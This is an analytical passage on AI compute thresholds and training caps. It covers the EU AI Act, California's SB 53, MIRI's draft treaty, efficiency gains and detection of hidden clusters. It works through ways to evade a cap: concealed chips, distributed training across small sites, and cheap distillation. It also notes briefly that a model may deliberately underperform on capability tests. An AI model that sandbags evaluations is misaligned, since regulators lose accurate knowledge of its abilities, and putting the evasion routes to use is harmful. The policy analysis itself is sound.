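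Adapting to the threat of biological weapons is harder. A company can often fix software within days or weeks, while vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and systems for detecting outbreaks usually take much longer to build. A single successful attack could also kill a very large number of people, so stopping most attempts is not enough. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation SaferAI found that the downloadable model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biological tasks. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or risky biological tasks in the evaluation.

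Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* is more hopeful. An attacker with a capable model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and governments can make these harder to obtain, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. That is a good reason to start screening now, but it may not be ready in time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves consider the US government poor at this kind of ordinary policymaking, and Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, especially if several new threats arrive together.

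Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restricting access gains a few months at most. Their estimate reflects a world where companies keep building larger models and releasing many of them. A cap that everyone observed could gain years if its margin were wide enough. But they also warn, and this applies fully to a cap, that a single breakthrough that greatly reduced the compute needed for training could suddenly remove the protection. The damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defences.

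A cap also changes the argument from warning time, because it stops developers from training the larger models that would provide the warning. A cap could give society longer to prepare for dangerous capabilities that existing models have already shown, provided those models don't spread. But a new capability might first appear in a model trained within the cap, and the warning would then last only until the method spread. Defenders would also lose the advantage of having stronger models than attackers, on which Project Glasswing depended.

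Governments could preserve some warning by allowing one closely supervised project to exceed the cap. Yudkowsky's version of the cap forbids this. A strict ban makes sense for a model that might escape human control, because the test itself could cause the disaster. Toner likewise says the case for adaptation does not cover loss of control, since people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves. An exception would be easier to defend for capabilities that are dangerous only if people misuse them.

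### Whether compute tracks risk well enough

Changing a threshold helps only if compute remains a reasonable guide to danger. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that it is too poor a guide. She points out that Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Better data and training techniques can replace compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models far below any legal threshold.

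A schedule for lowering the threshold can correct for average progress but not for differences between developers. If every developer becomes three times as efficient, a regulator can cut the threshold to a third and cover roughly the same capabilities as before. But with the 61-fold gap that Mertens found among smaller models, a regulator would have to set the threshold 61 times lower to cover the most efficient developer than to cover the least efficient one, and the lower threshold would also cover many weak models.

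Some of Hooker's examples overstate the problem because they compare models by number of parameters. A small model trained on far more text can use as much compute as a large one. Comparisons of training compute, such as the one between Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still support the main point.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands the purpose of a threshold, which serves only as a first filter before testing. EU law similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create, even though the number of users doesn't measure harm.

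Transformer argues that without some threshold, a regulator would have to demand costly evaluations of every new model, which would hurt start-ups most. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are often unavailable until after release. Hooker also wants to keep a threshold, but one that adjusts automatically and combines several measures.

The reply is convincing for harmless models above a threshold, because testing can free their developers from further duties. It is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody is required to test them and efficiency gains make them more common. A compute filter therefore needs either regular adjustment or a second way to cover the models it misses. The EU AI Act provides a second way by letting the European Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds.

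A cap has no testing stage, so its defenders can't use the same reply. But they need a narrower claim about compute than the one Hooker attacks. They only have to show that nobody can build the forbidden capability with less compute than the cap allows, not that compute predicts how dangerous each model is. Blocking harmless models makes the cap more burdensome but doesn't disprove this claim. One exceptionally efficient developer could disprove it by building the forbidden capability with compute below the cap.

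## Ways to keep a threshold tied to capability, and how low it can be enforced

A threshold keeps its effect only if officials change the number, or the rules for what counts towards it, often enough to offset efficiency gains. They can do this case by case or with an automatic formula. But a cap that keeps falling will eventually forbid training runs too small for inspectors to find.

### Changing the number by law

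Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, so that it reflects "the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is secondary law that it writes itself. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend to six. This procedure is quick enough if the Commission uses it, because in six months efficiency gains would loosen the threshold only 1.7-fold if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), or 3.2-fold if it rises tenfold (g = 10).

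The Commission does not seem to have used it yet. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) that it planned to brief member states that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The threshold was apparently still 10^25 FLOP in December 2026, three years after legislators agreed on it. Over three years, efficiency gains loosen a fixed threshold 27-fold at g = 3 and 1,000-fold at g = 10.

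The US executive order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Heim and Koessler recommended a check at least every couple of months. The reporting threshold was still 10^26 operations when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

California gives its officials less power. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the law California passed instead, the Department of Technology only makes yearly recommendations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the Legislature has to adopt any change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

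Under the review clause in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the definition should cover models at the frontier of AI development, which favours raising the threshold as the largest runs grow. The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test would track danger more closely than a FLOP count, but it does badly on these three criteria, while a FLOP count does well on all of them.

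Other legislators have copied the 2023 figure of 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports it in New York's law, a bill that Illinois passed in 2026, and the draft Great American AI Act that two members of Congress released in June. The federal draft would also require yearly recommendations on its definitions, starting in 2028.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a lower US threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later, because dangerous models may eventually require less compute.

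On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, argued that a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If he meant Anthropic's proposal, its financial conditions would exempt most small developers. His figure of 10^27 for leading models is also hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26.

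An international agreement would need a faster procedure, because one discovery can remove years of margin at once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), the full text of MIRI's draft, cites an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The draft lets the head of a technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

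Either government could therefore veto an emergency reduction and restore the higher cap. Keeping the lower cap until both governments agreed to raise it would be safer, but they might then be less willing to give the technical body the power to lower it.

### Automatic schedules

Reducing the cap at a fixed yearly rate avoids these votes. Governments agree on a starting cap and a rate, and later caps follow without any new measurement. If the cap falls threefold each year, monthly steps of just under 9% would give developers little reason to rush before each reduction. Governments also have to decide which day's cap applies to a long run, because a three-month run that exactly meets the cap on its first day would be 32% above the cap on its last.

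The schedule fails if the chosen rate is wrong. Suppose governments start with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and lower it 3-fold a year, but efficiency actually improves 10-fold a year:

| Years after the start | Cap in force (FLOP) | Cap needed to hold capability constant (FLOP) | Effective compute the cap permits (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
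| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^21 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 10^19 | 4.1 × 10^26 |

The permitted effective compute grows by 10/3, or about 3.3-fold, each year. If s is the yearly reduction in the cap, the lifetime formula becomes

T = ln(margin) / ln(g/s)

With GPT-5's margin of 66, the cap lasts 3.5 years, compared with 1.8 years if governments had left it unchanged, so even a schedule that is much too slow nearly doubles how long the cap lasts. But the failure is easy to overlook, because after five years the legal limit is 243 times stricter even though the effective compute it permits has grown 410-fold. Governments that noticed the mistake after three years would have to cut the cap 37-fold at once to restore the original level of effective compute.

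Another automatic rule ties the threshold to the largest training run so far. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at that run's compute or at a tenth of it. A tenth of Grok 4's estimated compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that would cover GPT-5 but miss DeepSeek-V4-Pro. As long as larger runs are legal, this threshold rises with the frontier, about fivefold a year. That may suit a regulator who only wants reports on the largest projects, but a single wasteful run can raise the threshold for everyone. The rule also requires reliable compute figures, which developers usually keep secret.

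The rule makes little sense for a cap, because if nobody may exceed the largest existing run, the record never changes and the cap stays fixed.

### A limit in effective compute

Governments could instead write the cap in effective compute. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP using 2026 methods, a developer whose methods were later five times as efficient could use only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. In principle, this makes the same adjustment that a falling cap is meant to make.

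Inspectors would need an agreed reference model, an agreed measure of performance and a new estimate of efficiency whenever methods changed. The choice of reference model matters a great deal, as the comparison with LSTMs showed. Heim and Koessler point out that loss is fairly easy to measure but is a poor guide to real-world abilities, while capability tests are closer to what regulators care about but their scores can jump suddenly. The parties would also have to agree on how far to fine-tune a model before testing it and which prompting methods to allow.

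Applying an average efficiency estimate to all developers would leave the cap open to dispute. If the parties accepted Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold a year, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere between 4 × 10^20 and 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, and governments that disagreed about AI could argue for the end of the range they preferred. An average would also be far too generous to an unusually efficient developer.

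Inspectors could avoid relying on the average by having each developer train a few small models, which they would then compare with the reference. This would work poorly for scale-dependent innovations, which look unimportant in small runs. A developer would also have a reason to leave its best methods out of the test. Catching this would require access to closely guarded secrets, and publishing the results could reveal how far ahead a company was.

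For these reasons, Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 not to use effective compute for the time being and said it was better suited to companies' internal rules. Anthropic, for instance, originally promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on a later revision of the company's safety policy. An error in Anthropic's estimate would lead it to test a model somewhat early or late, whereas the same error might lead a government enforcing a cap to forbid a harmless run or permit a dangerous one.

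### A ban with a monitored range below it

The draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to keep the cap tied to the same level of capability by stopping efficiency from improving in monitored runs, which are those between 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^24. For each of these runs, the developer must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing before it starts.

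Inspectors would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The list is meant to keep g at 1 in this range by excluding algorithms developed after the agreement. Inspectors may also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.

The draft's definition of methods includes ways of selecting and generating data, although these are harder to police than algorithms. It excludes prompting and other techniques that leave the model's parameters unchanged, so people could keep finding better ways to use a finished model.

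The design still depends on MIRI's gambles that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with pre-agreement methods, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with new methods developed illegally. At g = 10, two years of successful illegal research would make a 10^22 FLOP run equivalent to a 10^24 FLOP run at the start of the agreement.

Scher and colleagues also hope that monitored runs will show the technical body how much progress continues despite the ban, so that it can adjust the thresholds. But anyone with an illegal method has good reason to avoid monitored runs. Inspectors would mostly see the progress of people who obey the rules, and might wrongly conclude that efficiency had stopped improving.

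### Counting more of the compute

A regulator can also tighten a threshold by counting more kinds of computation towards it. The EU already counts compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, and the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines with an annex on training compute. The draft agreement closes a smaller loophole, which is that developers can do arithmetic in less precise number formats that chips process faster. It counts either the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

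Counting post-training compute removes an obvious way around a cap, but it keeps the cap effective only a little longer. If post-training adds 20% to the total, counting it is like lowering the cap by a factor of 1.2. At g = 3, efficiency gains cancel this in two months. If developers use as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the factor is 2, and efficiency gains cancel it in about seven and a half months at g = 3 and in less than four at g = 10.

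A developer who starts from someone else's model is a harder case. According to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU normally treats someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reasoning training that turned ordinary models into much stronger ones probably added less than 20% to the original training compute, so a company could make a similar improvement without reaching the EU's one-third threshold.

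The draft agreement is stricter. It allows at most 10^23 FLOP of further training on models that predate it. Published estimates imply that training R1 from its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took well over 10^23 FLOP, so reasoning training on that scale would probably be illegal. Such a limit must also apply to the total compute of successive runs, or developers could split a long run into shorter, legal ones.

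Distillation is much cheaper. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of R1's output, the amount that Epoch AI considers sufficient, takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about a sixtieth of the draft's monitoring threshold. Counting the computation that produced the outputs would hardly change the result. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so generating 4 billion tokens takes roughly 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

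A regulator could instead add all of the teacher's training compute to the student's total. Any student of R1 would then exceed 10^24 FLOP, which would in effect ban distilling from R1. Such a ban would be clear in law but hard to enforce, because outputs from strong models are widespread on the web, and an inspector who finds some in a dataset cannot easily tell whether a developer included them on purpose.

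Inference compute is even harder to include, because a developer does not know in advance how much computation people will use for each answer. A government could limit how much a company uses per answer, and inspectors might be able to check this at a large data centre, but they could not check it for a downloaded model on a privately owned machine. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling inference would require more invasive measures, and give this as a reason to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

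### Capability tests as a second stage

Efficiency gains weaken a reporting threshold less when it serves only as a first filter for deciding which models to test, as Heim and Koessler propose. The regulator can then set the threshold low because expensive requirements apply only to models whose test results raise concern.

The EU needs a separate way to designate capable models that fall below its compute threshold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, includes a method that combines results from many benchmarks into a compact measure of capability. The Commission could use it to compare any model with the most advanced ones, regardless of training compute. But the EU has left its compute threshold unchanged, and according to LexisNexis, the Commission has delayed the designation criteria that would help it deal with models the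 threshold misses.

Tests can miss capabilities, and a model may deliberately underperform. Nobody can test a small developer's unreleased model without knowing it exists. Benchmarks become outdated as models master them, so regulators would have to replace the tests regularly as well.

A cap has no testing stage, but governments can still use tests to decide when to lower it. If models trained with 10^23 FLOP this year perform as well as last year's models trained with 10^24, efficiency has improved tenfold on that test. Governments could use such comparisons each year to correct an automatic schedule for lowering the cap, instead of relying on the initial rate. To be safe, they would have to lower the cap before any model reached the forbidden level of capability, and sudden jumps in ability make that difficult.

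### How small a run inspectors can find

All of these methods may eventually require a very low cap. Whether governments can enforce one depends on how many chips someone can use without inspectors noticing. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 leading chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

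MIRI's draft requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at half its top speed in a low-precision format. At that rate, 16 of them need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 730 days to reach 10^24. MIRI thinks inspectors might detect such an unusually long run, but doubts that they could reliably monitor clusters this small.

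At the same speed, 100 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 117 days. Clusters that inspectors might struggle to find could therefore already reach the draft's cap. The draft gives its parties 120 days to locate all chips in clusters above the limit, and inspectors would then have to track new and resold chips. A group that hid 100 chips during those first months could complete an illegal run before the end of the year.

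Lowering the cap makes this worse. If the cap falls 3-fold a year, the cluster limit must fall just as fast so that a run at the cap still takes 730 days. The limit then drops from 16 H100s to one after 2.5 years, or after 1.2 years if the cap falls 10-fold a year.

If the cluster limit stays at 16, one can ask when the falling cap comes within reach of smaller machines. In a discussion of MIRI's thresholds, a reader put the time a single H100 needs for 10^20 FLOP at 27 hours and argued that a plan should avoid having to enforce limits that low. A home computer a tenth as fast would need 11 days. For a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP, the dates are as follows, with the date for a constant hardware budget in brackets:

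| Machine and time that suffice for a run at the cap | Size of the run (FLOP) | Cap falls 3-fold a year | Cap falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 90 days | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 years (1.5) | 0.9 years (0.8) |
| 16 H100s, one week | 10^22 | 4.2 years (3.4) | 2.0 years (1.8) |
| One H100, 27 hours | 10^20 | 8.4 years (6.8) | 4.0 years (3.6) |

The bracketed figures assume that the same money buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year, the rate Scher and Thiergart estimated. At that rate, a $500,000 cluster would cost about $135,000 after five years, so more people could afford an illegal one. Cheaper chips would not loosen the limit of 16 H100s, because the draft defines it by computing power rather than price.

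A cap that starts higher takes longer to reach these levels. Starting at 10^26 FLOP adds 4.2 years if the cap falls 3-fold a year and 2 years if it falls 10-fold. But a higher cap leaves a smaller margin at the outset.

Training across several sites makes the dates earlier. Ten groups of 16 H100s would need 73 days for 10^24 FLOP if they worked together perfectly, and 146 days if slow connections halved their speed. Developers can reduce communication by letting each site train separately for many steps before combining the results. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format, which an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about two minutes.

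The draft agreement treats chips that are networked for a joint task as one cluster, so this arrangement would be illegal. It would be hard to prove, though, because each site would look like a permitted small cluster and inspectors would have to find out that the sites were cooperating. At half speed, the ten sites together do five times as much computation as one site at full speed. For a cap that falls 3-fold a year, this brings the first date in the table forward from 1.9 years to about five months.

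### What an unenforceable cap still does

Let F be the largest run that someone can complete without inspectors noticing. Lowering the cap below F does not stop anyone who is willing to break the law. If the forbidden capability needs R FLOP at the start, someone can train it in secret once efficiency gains have reduced that need to F. The longest time for which any cap can prevent this is therefore

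T_max = ln(R/F) / ln(g)

Suppose R is 10^27 and F is 10^23, slightly less than 16 H100s can do in 90 days. The protection lasts at most 8.4 years at g = 3, or four years at g = 10. If cheaper chips raise F 1.3-fold a year, these times shrink to 6.8 and 3.6 years. A cap that governments lower at exactly the right speed expires on the same date as one they set at F on the first day, but it lets people train larger models in the meantime.

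A cap below F would still restrain law-abiding companies, which have most of the money, chips and experienced researchers. That could delay a dangerous capability considerably, because a secret group would have to discover or steal the necessary methods and run its experiments on hidden hardware. The cap would offer much less protection if efficient methods became public, or if a single violation could cause a catastrophe.

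Governments can also try to reduce F. Tracking chips well enough to make F ten times smaller would add 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. The draft would halt production at factories that inspectors can't monitor and let the executive council limit the number of new AI chips each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips with secure built-in monitoring would take two to five years to develop. A cap that falls 3-fold a year would be 9 times lower after two years and 243 times lower after five.

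Built-in monitoring does little about consumer computers that people already own. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that an agreement must also restrict research, because only a lower g would keep the required compute out of reach of ordinary machines for long.

A regulator has no reason to set reporting thresholds this low. Once compute no longer separates risky developers from harmless ones, the regulator can select companies by revenue or research spending, as Anthropic proposes in part, and test their most capable models. That would miss a dangerous model from a small group, but so would a FLOP threshold that the group could ignore undetected.
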